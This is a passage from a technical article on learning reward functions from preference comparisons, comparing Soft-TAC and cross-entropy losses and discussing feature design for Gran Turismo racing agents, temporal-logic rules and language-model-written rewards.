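where $\Delta G$ is the first drive's return minus the second's. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, passing through 0 when the returns are equal. The constant $\alpha$ sets how steep it is. As $\alpha$ grows, each correctly ordered pair counts as almost exactly 1 and each reversed pair as almost exactly −1, so in data without ties the average approaches TAC. Muslimani and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ throughout.

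Training minimises one minus this average. For a single untied label the loss and its gradient are

$$\ell_{ST}(m) = 1 - \tanh(\alpha m), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell_{ST}}{\partial w} = -\alpha\big(1 - \tanh^2(\alpha m)\big)\,\Delta\Phi.$$

Both gradients point along $\Delta\Phi$ and differ only in the factor in front, which sets how strongly a label moves the weights. With $\alpha = 1$ the factors are:

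| Margin | Cross-entropy | Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|
| −5 (confidently wrong) | 0.993 | 0.0002 |
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.010 |
| −1 | 0.731 | 0.420 |
| 0 (undecided) | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.420 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.010 |
| 5 (confidently right) | 0.007 | 0.0002 |

Cross-entropy gives the most influence to the labels that the current weights contradict most. Soft-TAC gives the most influence to labels near the boundary, and equally little to labels that the weights strongly contradict or easily satisfy.

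The two losses are closely related. Since $\tanh(m) = 2/(1+e^{-2m}) - 1$, the Soft-TAC loss at $\alpha = 1$ equals $2(1-P)$, where $P$ is the Bradley–Terry probability of the judge's answer with all returns doubled. Cross-entropy uses the negative logarithm of a Bradley–Terry probability, which grows without bound as the probability falls to zero. Soft-TAC is instead proportional to the probability's shortfall from 1, so the loss on a single label never exceeds 2.

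Other researchers have used losses of this shape for preference data. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) analyses a class of them, including the sigmoid-based loss of an earlier method called Robust Preference Optimization.

### One wrong label among five

Muslimani and colleagues show the effect with a toy problem. Five items have the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each item's reward is its value times a single weight $w$. Four of the judge's five labels are correct, placing 1 above 0, 2 above 1, 3 above 2 and 4 above 3. The fifth mistakenly places 2 above 4.

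Each correct label has a margin of $w$ and the wrong one has a margin of $-2w$. Cross-entropy settles where the gradients cancel:

$$\frac{4}{1 + e^{w}} = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-2w}}.$$

The solution is $w \approx 0.53$, where the wrong label's gradient has a size of 1.48 and each correct label's has a size of 0.37, so one wrong label balances four correct ones. The gradients measured in the toy experiment are close to this, at about 1.5 for the wrong label and 0.3 to 0.4 for the correct ones. The wrong label has so much influence because it compares items two steps apart, which doubles its feature difference, and because any positive weight contradicts it.

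Under Soft-TAC, the gradient has size $4(1-\tanh^2 w)$ for the correct labels together and $2(1-\tanh^2 2w)$ for the wrong one. The first is larger at every weight, so the gradients never cancel and the weight keeps rising as long as training continues. After 40 passes through the five labels, the weight was about 2.3, and the wrong label's gradient had shrunk to about 0.0006, compared with 0.035 for each correct label.

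Cross-entropy gives a smaller weight, but both weights are positive, so both put the five items in the right order. Both also agree with the same four of the five labels and have a TAC of 0.6.

If the fifth label had been a worse mistake, placing 0 above 4, its feature difference would be 4, equal to the sum of the correct labels' differences. Cross-entropy loss would then be lowest at a weight of exactly zero, and the reward would treat all five items alike. Training with Soft-TAC would still increase any positive starting weight. Soft-TAC's advantage therefore depends on the wrong labels having large feature differences. If an expert swaps two nearly identical races, the mistake has little effect under either loss.

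### Why the size of the weights matters

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies every margin by that number. No margin changes sign, so every pair keeps its order. Muslimani and colleagues proved in 2025 that TAC doesn't change when all rewards are rescaled in this way, or when the same constant is added to every step's reward in a task without end. (The second part doesn't carry over to races of different durations, where a constant bonus per step favours the longer race.)

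Preference labels can show that passing matters three times as much as contact, but not whether the weights should be 3 and 1 or 300 and 100. If the program learns every weight, the scale hardly matters, because the same driving collects the most reward either way.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the size of the weight represents how consistent the judge is. In the toy problem, a weight of 0.53 means the judge is predicted to get neighbouring items right 63% of the time, and a weight of 2.3 raises that to 91%. The judge did make one mistake in five, so the smaller weight isn't unreasonable. Under cross-entropy, the error counts as evidence that the judge is unreliable in general.

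The size of the learned weights affects the driving when designers fix the other weights. For example, a dive down the inside of a corner might slow both cars, so that the agent covers 15 metres less than if it had waited but gains 10 metres on the other car. With the progress weight fixed at 1.0 and an overtaking weight of $w_o$, the dive earns $10\,w_o - 15$ more reward than waiting. If a judge labels the dive as more aggressive, the label implies only that $w_o > 1.5$.

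Overtaking weights of 1.6 and 15 are both consistent with that label, but they would produce very different drivers. With a weight of 1.6, the agent benefits from sacrificing up to 16 metres of progress to gain those 10 metres on its opponent. With a weight of 15, it benefits from sacrificing up to 150 metres, so it would give up most of a straight to pass one car.

These weights are all equally consistent with the labels, so the details of the fitting determine which ones a run ends with. Under Soft-TAC, a weight can keep growing after the order has stopped changing, as in the toy problem, until training ends. Muslimani and colleagues stopped training after 50 passes without improvement in their measures of fit, and capped the racing weights at 15. The six Soft-TAC runs for fast driving ended with progress weights from about 4 to 8, all with a TAC of 0.97.

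In Gran Turismo, the scale of the reward still has some effect even when every weight is learned. The algorithm that trains the driver adds a small bonus for varied actions, with a fixed coefficient of 0.01. Larger rewards make that bonus relatively smaller, which weakens the driver's incentive to experiment.

### Two theorems and their conditions

Muslimani and colleagues prove two results about Soft-TAC. One is that a reward function minimises the loss exactly when it agrees with every label. This holds if the labels contain no errors or circular preferences, at least one available reward fits them all, and $\alpha$ tends to infinity. In that limit, each correctly ordered pair has a loss of 0, each pair with equal returns 1, and each reversed pair 2, so the total is zero only if every pair is in the right order.

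According to the other, more ambitious result, the best reward is the same under noisy labels as under clean ones, even if some pairs are more error-prone than others. This relies on a theorem from *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) about symmetric losses, which add up to a constant when summed over all possible labels.

For two possible labels, the reasoning takes one line. Soft-TAC's losses for an answer and its opposite always add up to 2. If the judge gets a particular pair wrong with probability $\eta$, the expected loss on that pair is

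$$(1-\eta)\,\ell(m) + \eta\,\ell(-m) = (1 - 2\eta)\,\ell(m) + 2\eta,$$

where $m$ is now the margin under the correct label. The noise adds a constant, which has no effect on the best weights, and shrinks the pair's importance by a factor of $1-2\eta$. If $\eta$ is the same for every pair and below one half, all of them shrink equally and the best weights stay where they were. This holds at $\alpha = 1$ as well as in the limit.

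Real judges make more errors on some pairs than on others. The error-prone pairs then lose more of their weight in the loss, so a reward that fits a few of them poorly can end up with a lower loss than the reward that was best on clean labels. Only a reward with zero loss on all the clean labels is certain to remain the best, because reweighting the pairs leaves its loss at zero. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) gives the same condition.

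The experiments don't meet this condition exactly, because with $\alpha = 1$ and finite weights the loss never reaches zero. A correctly ordered pair with a margin of 0.5 still has a loss of 0.54. This matters less if the program learns every weight, since multiplying all the weights by 100 has the same effect as setting $\alpha$ to 100. Raising $\alpha$ itself doesn't help much, because in the limit the gradient vanishes almost everywhere and training can't proceed.

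More seriously, there may be no available reward that fits all the clean labels. The best Soft-TAC reward for Lunar Lander has a TAC of 0.88, so it puts about nine of the 148 pairs in the wrong order. The expert may have mislabeled those pairs, or may have labeled them correctly for reasons that the eight features can't express. The theorem covers only the first case, and we can't tell which is true from the labels alone.

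Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry also give a weaker guarantee for when the condition fails. Let $\rho$ be the lowest possible loss on clean labels, and $\eta_{max}$ the error rate on the most error-prone pair. With two possible labels, the clean loss of the reward learned from noisy labels is at most

$$\frac{\rho}{1 - 2\eta_{max}}.$$

Suppose the best possible reward gets 10% of the clean pairs wrong, which makes $\rho = 0.2$ for large $\alpha$. If the judge is wrong at most 25% of the time on any pair, the learned reward gets at most 20% of the clean pairs wrong. If the judge is wrong 40% of the time on the hardest pair, the bound rises to 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

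Ties cause a further problem. The proof in the Soft-TAC paper counts three possible labels (above, below and tied), which would let the judge be wrong on up to two-thirds of the answers. But a tie has a Soft-TAC loss of 1 for any weights, so data with ties can't reach zero loss. Without ties there are two labels, and the limit is one half. The constant loss also means that Soft-TAC learns nothing when a judge says two drives are equally aggressive, whereas cross-entropy would bring their returns closer together.

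Cross-entropy has no such guarantee, because it is a strictly proper loss. According to *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021), a model trained with such a loss learns the probabilities of the noisy labels instead of the clean ones. This is a drawback if the noise comes from careless clicking, but an advantage if the judge chooses as the Bradley–Terry model describes, because the error rate on each pair then indicates how far apart the two returns are.

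### Correct labels with no influence

The program has only the margin, which can't identify mistaken labels because a correct label can also have a large negative margin. In the forced pass, for example, the judge was right, but the margin under the default weights was −3. Cross-entropy corrected the order in three steps. Soft-TAC's first step would have been about 97 times smaller at the same learning rate. Adam compensates for small gradients when they are all small, but not when other pairs in the data have gradients a hundred times larger.

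The starting weights matter more under Soft-TAC than under cross-entropy. For a reward that is a weighted sum, the cross-entropy loss is convex, so gradient descent approaches the same minimum loss from any starting weights. Soft-TAC's loss can have several local minima. If the starting weights strongly contradict a group of correct labels, those labels may never gain enough influence to change the weights. Muslimani and colleagues drew the starting weights at random and repeated each fit several times, which gives some chance of noticing this problem.

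They argue that labels should have little influence if no weights could satisfy them, for example because they depend on something the features leave out. This makes sense if the aim is to find the best weights for the existing features. But if a steward keeps marking races as aggressive because of blocking, and no feature measures blocking, those labels are the most useful in the collection, because they show that the reward needs another feature. Someone who uses Soft-TAC should look through the misordered pairs after fitting, because their labels may have had almost no effect on the weights.

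Christiano and colleagues limited the damage from mistaken labels without changing the cross-entropy loss, by assuming that a judge answers at random 10% of the time. The model then never gives an answer a probability below 5%. At a margin of −3, this roughly halves a label's influence, from 0.95 to 0.44, and at −5 it cuts it to 0.11. A correct label that the current weights contradict therefore keeps a good deal of its influence, while an absurd one loses most of it. Muslimani and colleagues compared Soft-TAC only with plain cross-entropy, so their results don't show whether it would beat this older correction.

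Wrong labels do a different kind of harm when the reward is a large neural network, because the network can often fit them all. A reward with two weights can't memorise individual mistakes, so the fitted weights are a compromise between the wrong labels and the correct ones. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which deep networks fitted completely random labels on standard image collections.

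### Results outside racing

Muslimani and colleagues first tested how well people could set reward weights by hand. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners tried to find eight weights for Lunar Lander that matched an expert's preferences. Six of them saw the TAC of each attempt and five did not. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with TAC and 20% of the time in the group without ($p = 0.042$). In the group without TAC, one person's agents landed 99% of the time and the other four people's agents never landed on the pad. Even with TAC, people changed their weights 44 times on average.

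The team then fitted the eight weights to all 148 of the expert's labels, ten times with each loss, and trained an agent on each resulting reward. The Soft-TAC agents landed on the pad 70% of the time and the cross-entropy agents 50%, but the difference was not statistically significant (adjusted $p = 0.29$). The published average and standard error for cross-entropy are consistent only with five agents that always landed on the pad and five that never did. With this much variation between agents, ten runs per loss provide little evidence about a 20-point gap.

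The two losses fitted the labels almost equally well. Average TAC was 0.84 for Soft-TAC and 0.83 for cross-entropy, a difference of less than one pair in 148. If the gap in landings is real, it must come from something other than how many labels each reward matched, such as the relative size of the weights.

A reward can order recorded landings less accurately than other rewards do and still teach an agent to land. Lunar Lander's default reward had a TAC of only 0.62, lower than that of any learned reward, yet the agents trained on it landed on the pad every time.

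For Reacher and for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must hop forwards, the team replaced the weighted sum with a group of three small neural networks. They fitted a separate reward to each person's ratings and scored the trained agents by each task's standard reward. In Reacher, Soft-TAC did better for six of the seven people. The reported $p$-value of 0.055 is from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in Soft-TAC's favour. A two-sided test would give 0.11. In Hopper, Soft-TAC did better for three people and worse for the other three ($p = 0.40$).

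## Deciding what the reward can express

Fitting picks the best reward from a set that the designers defined beforehand by choosing what the reward measures, which weights can change, and by how much. If no reward in that set matches the style the judge had in mind, neither more labels nor a better loss function will help.

### The features in the Gran Turismo reward

Muslimani and colleagues built their racing reward from hand-written features and learned the weights of three of them. Progress is $p_t - p_{t-1}$, where $p_t$ is the agent's position in metres along the centre line of the track at step $t$.

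Overtaking compares the agent with the set $N_t$ of nearby opponents, meaning those up to 20 metres behind it or 40 metres ahead. If opponent $i$ is at position $q_{i,t}$, the feature is the ground that the agent has gained on each of them, added up:

$$\text{overtaking}_t = \sum_{i \in N_t} \Big[(p_t - q_{i,t}) - (p_{t-1} - q_{i,t-1})\Big].$$

The collision feature is $\lVert v - v_i \rVert^2$, the squared velocity difference, when two cars touch and zero otherwise.

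When an opponent goes from 40 metres ahead of the agent to 20 metres behind it, the overtaking feature increases by 60 metres, regardless of how the agent got past. With the default weight of 0.5, this adds as much reward as 30 metres of progress. If the opponent then regains its 40-metre lead, the agent loses those 60 metres, so the reward encourages blocking.

These definitions miss some things that a judge would notice. An agent that follows two metres behind another car for a whole straight gains no ground, so it gets the same overtaking score as one that follows at 35 metres. Two cars that press against each other through a corner at nearly the same velocity add almost nothing to the collision feature. Muslimani and colleagues describe timid driving as keeping a distance, but none of the three features measures distance.

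For fast driving, the program learned only the progress weight. For aggressive and timid driving, it learned the overtaking and collision weights, and all other weights, including progress, stayed fixed. The fixed features follow GT Sophy's reward, with a few additions to make the racing more robust. According to *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, GT Sophy's reward also penalises time off the course, hitting walls and abrupt steering. Leaving the track counts as a sign of aggression, but the program apparently couldn't change how heavily the reward penalised it.

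The program also clipped the learned weights to between 0 and 15. The collision feature enters the reward as a penalty, so a weight of at least 0 sets the size of that penalty and can't turn it into a bonus. The lower limit had a large effect, but the upper limit probably had none, because the largest weight in any of the published racing rewards is 8.2.

### A pair of races that no permitted weights can order

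The timid labels are presumably the experts' ranking for aggression reversed, though the paper doesn't say so outright. If they are, a linear reward with no limits on its weights can learn timid driving for free. Suppose that the weights $w$ agree with a label for aggression, so that $w \cdot \Delta\Phi > 0$. Reversing the label turns $\Delta\Phi$ into $-\Delta\Phi$, and the weights $-w$ then agree with it, because

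$$(-w) \cdot (-\Delta\Phi) = w \cdot \Delta\Phi > 0.$$

Flipping every sign would therefore produce a timid reward that fits exactly as many labels as the aggressive one. (It would also flip the weight on progress and reward the agent for going backwards, so in practice the designers would flip only the style weights and let them outweigh the rest.)

Because the overtaking weight has a lower limit of zero, the program can remove the incentive to pass but can't penalise passing.

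In an invented example, two races differ only in overtaking and collisions. One driver is nervous, rarely passes anyone, and brakes so early that other cars rear-end it. The other passes often and fairly cleanly. The judge marks the nervous driver as more timid.

| | Nervous driver | Frequent passer |
|---|---|---|
| Ground gained on opponents (m) | 100 | 400 |
| Squared speed differences at contact, added up | 50 | 20 |
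| Return with overtaking 0.5, collision 0.5 | 25 | 190 |
| Return with overtaking 0, collision 2 | −100 | −40 |
| Return with overtaking 0, collision 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Return with overtaking −1, collision 1 (not permitted) | −150 | −420 |

A timid reward should give the nervous driver the higher return:

$$100\,w_o - 50\,w_c > 400\,w_o - 20\,w_c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad -300\,w_o - 30\,w_c > 0.$$

No non-negative weights satisfy this. The program can at best produce a tie, by setting both weights to zero. A reward that penalised passing as well as contact would order the pair correctly.

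Even if neither driver touches anyone, the condition becomes $-300\,w_o > 0$, which is still impossible. The ranking of any pair in which the timid driver only passes less often then depends on the fixed features, which nobody chose as measures of timidity. These features seem to affect the fitting. All the published timid rewards have an overtaking weight of zero, yet their TAC scores, which are all below zero, vary with the collision weight. That couldn't happen if contact were the only thing in the return.

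Muslimani and colleagues don't explain the lower limit, and for Lunar Lander they allowed weights from −200 to 200. But there is a good case for the limit in racing. With an overtaking weight of −1, an agent would gain 60 points each time a car came up from behind, passed it and pulled away. It might learn to pull over and wait, as Sony AI's agent with very large collision penalties did. A negative collision weight would reward the agent for ramming other cars. All six aggressive rewards fitted with cross-entropy have a collision weight of exactly zero, so the limit may well have kept those weights from going negative.

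The designers could have added a feature for timid driving, such as the average gap to the nearest car, instead of removing the limit. A positive weight on this feature would reward the agent for keeping its distance from other cars without rewarding it for being overtaken.

### Adding a learned feature

Someone has to think of the missing feature first. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, let a neural network supply one. Their reward for simulated highway driving is

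$$r = w_{hc} \cdot \phi_{hc}(x) + w_{nn}\,\phi_{nn}(x),$$

where $x$ describes the situation, $\phi_{hc}$ holds four hand-written features and $\phi_{nn}$ is the output of a small network. The hand-written features cover staying in lane, keeping speed, heading along the road and avoiding collisions. The last of these is

$$-\exp\!\big[-\big(7(x_r - x_h)^2 + 3(y_r - y_h)^2\big)\big],$$

where $(x_r, y_r)$ is the position of the automated car and $(x_h, y_h)$ that of the other car. It is −1 when the two positions coincide and rises towards zero as the cars separate. Unlike the Gran Turismo collision feature, it can therefore distinguish a close follower from a distant one before they touch.

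Katz and colleagues also restricted the weights on the hand-written features to zero or above, to narrow the search, and wrote those features so that higher values are better. A learned feature needs only a positive weight, because the network can give a low value to anything a person dislikes.

The network takes the car's lateral position, heading and speed, along with its distance from the other car, and returns a number between −1 and 1. It has one hidden layer of 100 units and about 600 parameters. The team trained it with cross-entropy on 70 answers from each person, used another 30 to select the best training runs, and tested the result on 75 more pairs.

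The extra feature improved predictions of choices on the test pairs for 14 of the 15 participants, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the person whose choices the hand-written features already predicted best. The test pairs weren't used in training, so the gains can't come from memorising answers. But a fifth hand-written feature might have done as well, so the experiment doesn't show that a network was necessary.

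The learned feature also made the best drives vary somewhat more from person to person. With only the hand-written features, they were almost identical, as Sadigh and colleagues had found in 2017. The exception was the drive for someone who had often chosen drives that went backwards. With the learned feature, all the drives stayed on the road and avoided collisions, except the drive for the one person for whom predictions hadn't improved. Katz and colleagues judged the variety by eye and didn't ask the participants whether they preferred their own drive.

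However, the reward is hard to interpret. The network has four inputs, so the team could only plot its output by holding some of them fixed. For one participant, the output peaks when the car points straight down the road and falls when the car gets close to the other car or leaves the lanes. It is highest when the car is just to the left of the other car, which the team interprets as a wish to keep up with traffic. Because the output combines heading, collision avoidance and position in one number, nobody can tell from its weight how much the person cares about any one of them.

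The weights on the hand-written features also become harder to interpret. For some people, the network gave higher values to turning right, and the weight on the hand-written heading feature was large enough to cancel this out. Someone reading that weight alone would conclude that these people cared a lot about driving straight, when part of the weight was only offsetting the network's higher values for right turns.

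Learned features also depend on which inputs the designers give the network. In the first version, the network received only the distance between the cars, not which one was in front, so the participant's plot had the same values ahead of the other car as behind it. When the team added an input for whether the gap was growing or shrinking, the plot showed that this person preferred to be ahead. The extra input didn't have the same effect for every participant.

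### Rules that preferences can't override

A more flexible reward can also learn preferences the designers don't want. Drivers sometimes prefer to roll past a stop sign, and a reward fitted to their answers may score rolling above stopping. If the reward is a weighted sum, a large enough gain in comfort or speed can outweigh a broken rule, unless the penalty is larger than any possible gain.

Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, replace the sum with a formula in signal temporal logic, a language for stating rules about quantities that change over time. A simple rule compares a measurement with a limit, such as "the gap is at least 10 metres". Its value at any moment is the margin by which the car meets the limit, which is negative if the car breaks it. The values combine as follows:

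- "Always" takes the smallest value over time, and "eventually" takes the largest.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.

The result for a whole drive is called its robustness, which is positive if the drive followed the rules and negative if it broke them.

To make room for preferences, the weighted version of the logic multiplies each part by a positive weight before comparing. For two rules joined by "and", the weighted robustness is

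$$r(\phi_1 \wedge \phi_2) = \min\big(w_1\, r(\phi_1),\; w_2\, r(\phi_2)\big).$$

Multiplying values by positive weights doesn't change their signs, so the smallest or largest of the weighted values has the same sign as it did before weighting. The weights can therefore change the ranking among drives that follow the rules, but they can't move a drive that breaks the rules above one that follows them.

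Take an invented rule that a car must always keep a gap of at least 10 metres and always stay below 30 metres per second:

| | Smallest gap margin | Smallest speed margin | Robustness, both weights 1 | Robustness, gap weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast with a long gap | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Slow with a short gap | 1 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Very slow, but too close | −2 | 10 | −2 | −8 |

If a person prefers the slow drive with the short gap, raising the gap weight can rank it first. No positive weights can rank the drive that came too close first, even though it has the largest speed margin of the three. If someone prefers that drive, the program does not fit that label and orders as many of the other pairs as it can to match their labels.

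The Gran Turismo program also prevented weights from going below zero, which ruled out a style the designers wanted. In Karagulle and colleagues' method, restricting weights to positive values provides the guarantee. Capping the weights at 1 does no harm, because they prove that if any positive weights order every pair correctly, some weights no larger than 1 do too.

Some rules, such as one requiring the car to come to a complete stop, can't be met with room to spare. The car's speed must equal zero, so the rule's robustness is never above zero and every legal drive ties. The team therefore uses a yes-or-no signal for whether the car has stopped, with a value of plus or minus infinity, so that the other parts of the formula rank the legal drives.

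In simulations of a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing, eight people per scenario each compared 50 pairs of drives, all of them legal. The team fitted weights to 35 of the pairs and predicted the other 15, repeating this with ten random splits. The best version of their method simply tried 1,000 random sets of weights and kept the best. At the stop sign it predicted 77.0% of the choices, against 75.7% for a Bradley–Terry model and 76.7% for a support vector machine, a standard classifier. At the crossing it predicted 91.4%, against 88.4% and 88.7%. Requiring a formula therefore cost nothing in accuracy here. (The participants answered the stop-sign questions twice, and all the methods did worse on people who were less consistent.)

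The safety test used one participant's stop-sign data and 100 new pairs, each with one legal and one illegal drive. After training on legal drives alone, the Bradley–Terry model chose the legal drive 40% of the time and the classifier 31%, both below chance. The logic-based method scored 100%, as it must by construction. Adding 50 mixed pairs to the training data raised the Bradley–Terry model to 87% and the classifier to 100%, so most of the errors came from the lack of violations in the original training data. A large fixed penalty for running the sign might also have solved the problem, but the team didn't test one.

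The guarantee covers only the ranking of drives. To make a car obey the rules, a controller must still find a drive with positive robustness and carry it out. Someone also has to write the rules precisely, which is difficult in racing. "Stay within the track limits" is easy to put into a formula, but "Don't cause a collision" needs a rule for assigning blame, and GT Sophy's designers never found one without loopholes.

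### Ranking Formula 1 drivers with a formula

Trying weights at random can miss the best ones. The search is difficult because the formula multiplies weights together and then takes minimums and maximums. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, simplify it in two steps. First they remove any part of the formula whose sign differs from that of the whole, because such a part can't affect the result under any weights. The values that remain all have the same sign, so the program can take logarithms of their sizes, which turns products into sums:

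$$\log(w \cdot r) = \log w + \log r.$$

This leaves a mixed-integer linear program, a type of problem that standard software can solve to a proven optimum if it has enough time.

They tested the method on the Italian Grand Prix at Monza. The formula joined five requirements with "and", concerning laps completed, starting position, the time gap to the car ahead, lap times and pit stops. The program fitted its weights to the finishing orders of 2021, 2022 and 2024 and predicted the order of 2025. The table gives the percentage of pairs of drivers that it put in the right order, with averages for random search:

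| | Training races | 2025 race |
|---|---|---|
| Finishers only, random search | 86.7 | 82.5 |
| Finishers only, new method | 92.9 | 81.7 |
| All drivers, random search | 81.2 | 78.8 |
| All drivers, new method | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| All drivers, new method, no lap times in the formula | 90.2 | 64.7 |

The new method always fits the training races better, but among finishers this didn't improve its predictions. Its advantage when retirements count is within the spread of the random searches, which had a standard deviation of 10.4 points. The last row is a clear case of overfitting. Without lap times, the program still found weights that matched 90% of the old results, and they predicted the new race much worse. A close fit to the labels is thus poor evidence that the formula contains the right ingredients. (The program also stopped after four hours, so even the training results may not be the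 best possible.)

The weights are at least readable. Among finishers, starting position mattered most, followed by lap times. When retirements were included, lap times mattered most, followed by laps completed. But the labels are race results, so the formula describes what correlates with finishing well, and starting position is weak evidence of how somebody drives. Karagulle and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept.

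### Rewards written by a language model

A language model can write new features as program code. The system in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* starts from a goal in plain English, such as "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". It then repeats these steps:

1. A language model writes ten candidate rewards, each a weighted sum of features that it has made up, and sets the weights. It works from the names and descriptions of the game's variables.
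2. The system computes each candidate's TAC on the comparisons collected so far and discards the worst five before any training.
3. It trains an agent on each of the remaining five.
4. A vision-language model, which can process images as well as text, compares all ten pairs of agents. A Bradley–Terry model turns the answers into a ranking.
5. A person watches the best agent and writes comments. The comments, the reward's code and a record of its training go into the next request to the language model.

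The team ran four rounds and then trained an agent fully on the final reward. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the rewards and GPT-4.1 to compare the agents. Both models have since been superseded.

Discarding candidates early could save a lot of time, because training twenty agents takes about 40 days on one high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStations, even with each agent getting only a fifth of a full GT Sophy training run. But the team found that TAC needed around 100 comparisons before it predicted comfortably better than chance which reward would produce the preferred agent. The search had no comparisons in the first round and only 30 by the last, so the team concluded that the filter probably contributed little.

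The model's comparisons were fairly good. Ten people who knew the game judged some of the same pairs, and the model agreed with them 74% of the time, while they agreed with each other 79% of the time. Most of the model's agreement came from the recorded data about the cars. It reached 71% with that data alone and 63% with video alone, although the people had only the videos. These figures are for good racing in general, and the model may do better or worse at recognising aggression.

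The team tested the system with one car on one track, Lake Maggiore, against 19 built-in drivers. An agent counted as valid if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the course than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. They repeated the whole search ten times in each of three versions:

| | Ten candidates per round | One candidate per round | Ten candidates, no human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
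| Valid agents | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Better average finish than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The human comments made the clearest difference. When a language model described the best agent's behaviour instead, the rewards tended to get worse from round to round, and most of the final agents hit other cars or left the course too much. A few written remarks per search from one of the paper's authors were enough to prevent this. The gap between ten candidates and one is smaller and could be due to chance. If it is real, it probably comes from training five agents and keeping the best, because the filter could do little.

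A weighted sum of overtaking and collision can't express some of the generated features. For example, the model included a bonus for passing without contact in 59% of the rewards. Combining a passing bonus with a contact penalty isn't equivalent, because a large enough gain in position can outweigh the penalty for a shove. A bonus only for passes without contact doesn't reward the shove at all.

However, the generated rewards generally differed more in their weights than in their features. When the team adjusted each reward's weights to match their best reward, the two correlated almost perfectly on average. The team also retrained agents on two poor rewards with adjusted weights. Agents did better with one reward, but with the other they finished higher and collided more. This suggests that a language model could propose the features and preference labels could set the weights, but the team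 left better tuning of the weights to future work.

The team also asked the system for two behaviours that nobody had trained in Gran Turismo 7 before: racing in reverse gear as fast as possible, and drifting as much as possible while otherwise racing normally. Reweighting progress, overtaking and collision could not produce either behaviour, because none of those features depends on which way the car points. The system produced both from a one-sentence description and human comments. The team ran it once for each behaviour and judged the results by watching, so there is no measure of how well the agents drive.

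## What comparisons reveal about a style and what they leave out

A reward function can learn only what its labels contain, even if it has the right features. Comparisons capture some judgments that are hard to get in other ways. A steward who ranks five races for aggression doesn't have to decide whether one of them deserves a six or a seven. By placing one late dive above three light taps from behind, the steward also weighs dives against taps, even if they would struggle to say how many taps equal a dive. Some styles are easier to recognise by contrast. A car following 15 metres behind another at 200 km/h may look normal on its own, but pushy next to a clip of a car that stays 40 metres back.

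The drawback of comparisons is that each answer gives little information. Bıyık points out that a demonstration shows what a person did at every step, while a comparison shows only which of two drives they ranked higher. In the expert labels for Gran Turismo, a ranking of five races picks one of 120 possible orders, which gives at most 6.9 bits of information. All 21 rankings together give at most 89 bits, about as much as eleven characters of plain text. That may be enough to fit two weights, but it leaves out a lot about how somebody drives.

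### Order without degree

A label records which of two drives is more aggressive, but not by how much. A driver who brakes slightly later than usual and a driver who forces a rival into the barrier both get the label "more aggressive" when compared with a driver who waits.

The Bradley–Terry model can estimate how much two drives differ in style if judges disagree about them. If 60 out of 100 judges call drive A more aggressive, the model puts the two returns $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ apart. If 90 do, the difference is 2.2. If all 100 agree, the difference could be any large number, so the model is least informative about the pairs that differ most obviously. The Gran Turismo data contain only one ranking of each group, so they have no disagreement from which to estimate the size of a difference.

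One remedy is to use sliders, which let people show how strongly they prefer one drive. Another is to change the criterion from "more aggressive", which has no upper limit and trains a policy to be as aggressive as the rest of the reward allows. A designer who wants a moderately aggressive opponent could ask which drive is closer to the intended level, so that a drive that is too aggressive loses the comparison. The reward would then need a feature that peaks at that level, such as closeness to a target gap, because a weighted sum of overtaking and collision can only rise or fall steadily as each feature grows.

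### Which behaviour decided it, and when

If one race has two more passes, one more collision and four more trips onto the grass than another, and an expert ranks it as more aggressive, the label doesn't record which of these differences mattered. A team can use feature questions to ask the expert directly. In a simulator, the team could also restart a race from the same moment, change only the pass, and ask for a new comparison. Muslimani and colleagues suggest that future work could compute alignment for each feature separately, to find which part of a reward conflicts with the judge's preferences.

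The label also doesn't record when the deciding behaviour happened. Three laps of Sarthe take over 13 minutes, or about 8,000 steps at GT Sophy's ten per second, and the expert may have based the ranking on one shove in the last lap. A summed reward can't single out that moment. It counts a metre gained in a violent dive the same as a metre gained on a straight against a less powerful car.

Shorter clips make it easier to locate the incident that decided an expert's ranking, but they split up longer behaviour, such as tailgating for half a lap, so a team would have to test which length works. It might be easier to have experts pause the video at that incident and record the timestamp. This would add a few seconds of work per race and show which parts of a race the features need to describe.

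### Judges who mean different things

Two careful judges can disagree because they mean different things by "aggressive". Suppose that one judge has passing in mind and another has blocking:

| | Passes | Blocks | Rank for the judge who counts passes | Rank for the judge who counts blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race A | 10 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Race B | 0 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Race C | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Adding the two counts ranks race C first, although neither judge did. Fitting one reward to the pooled labels is worse. The judges disagree about every pair, so cross-entropy is lowest when all three races have equal returns. With one weight for passes and one for blocks, the returns are equal only when both weights are zero. An agent trained on this reward has no incentive to pass or block, and neither judge would call it aggressive.

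Soft-TAC does no better. The two judges' gradients cancel exactly, so the weights stay wherever they started.

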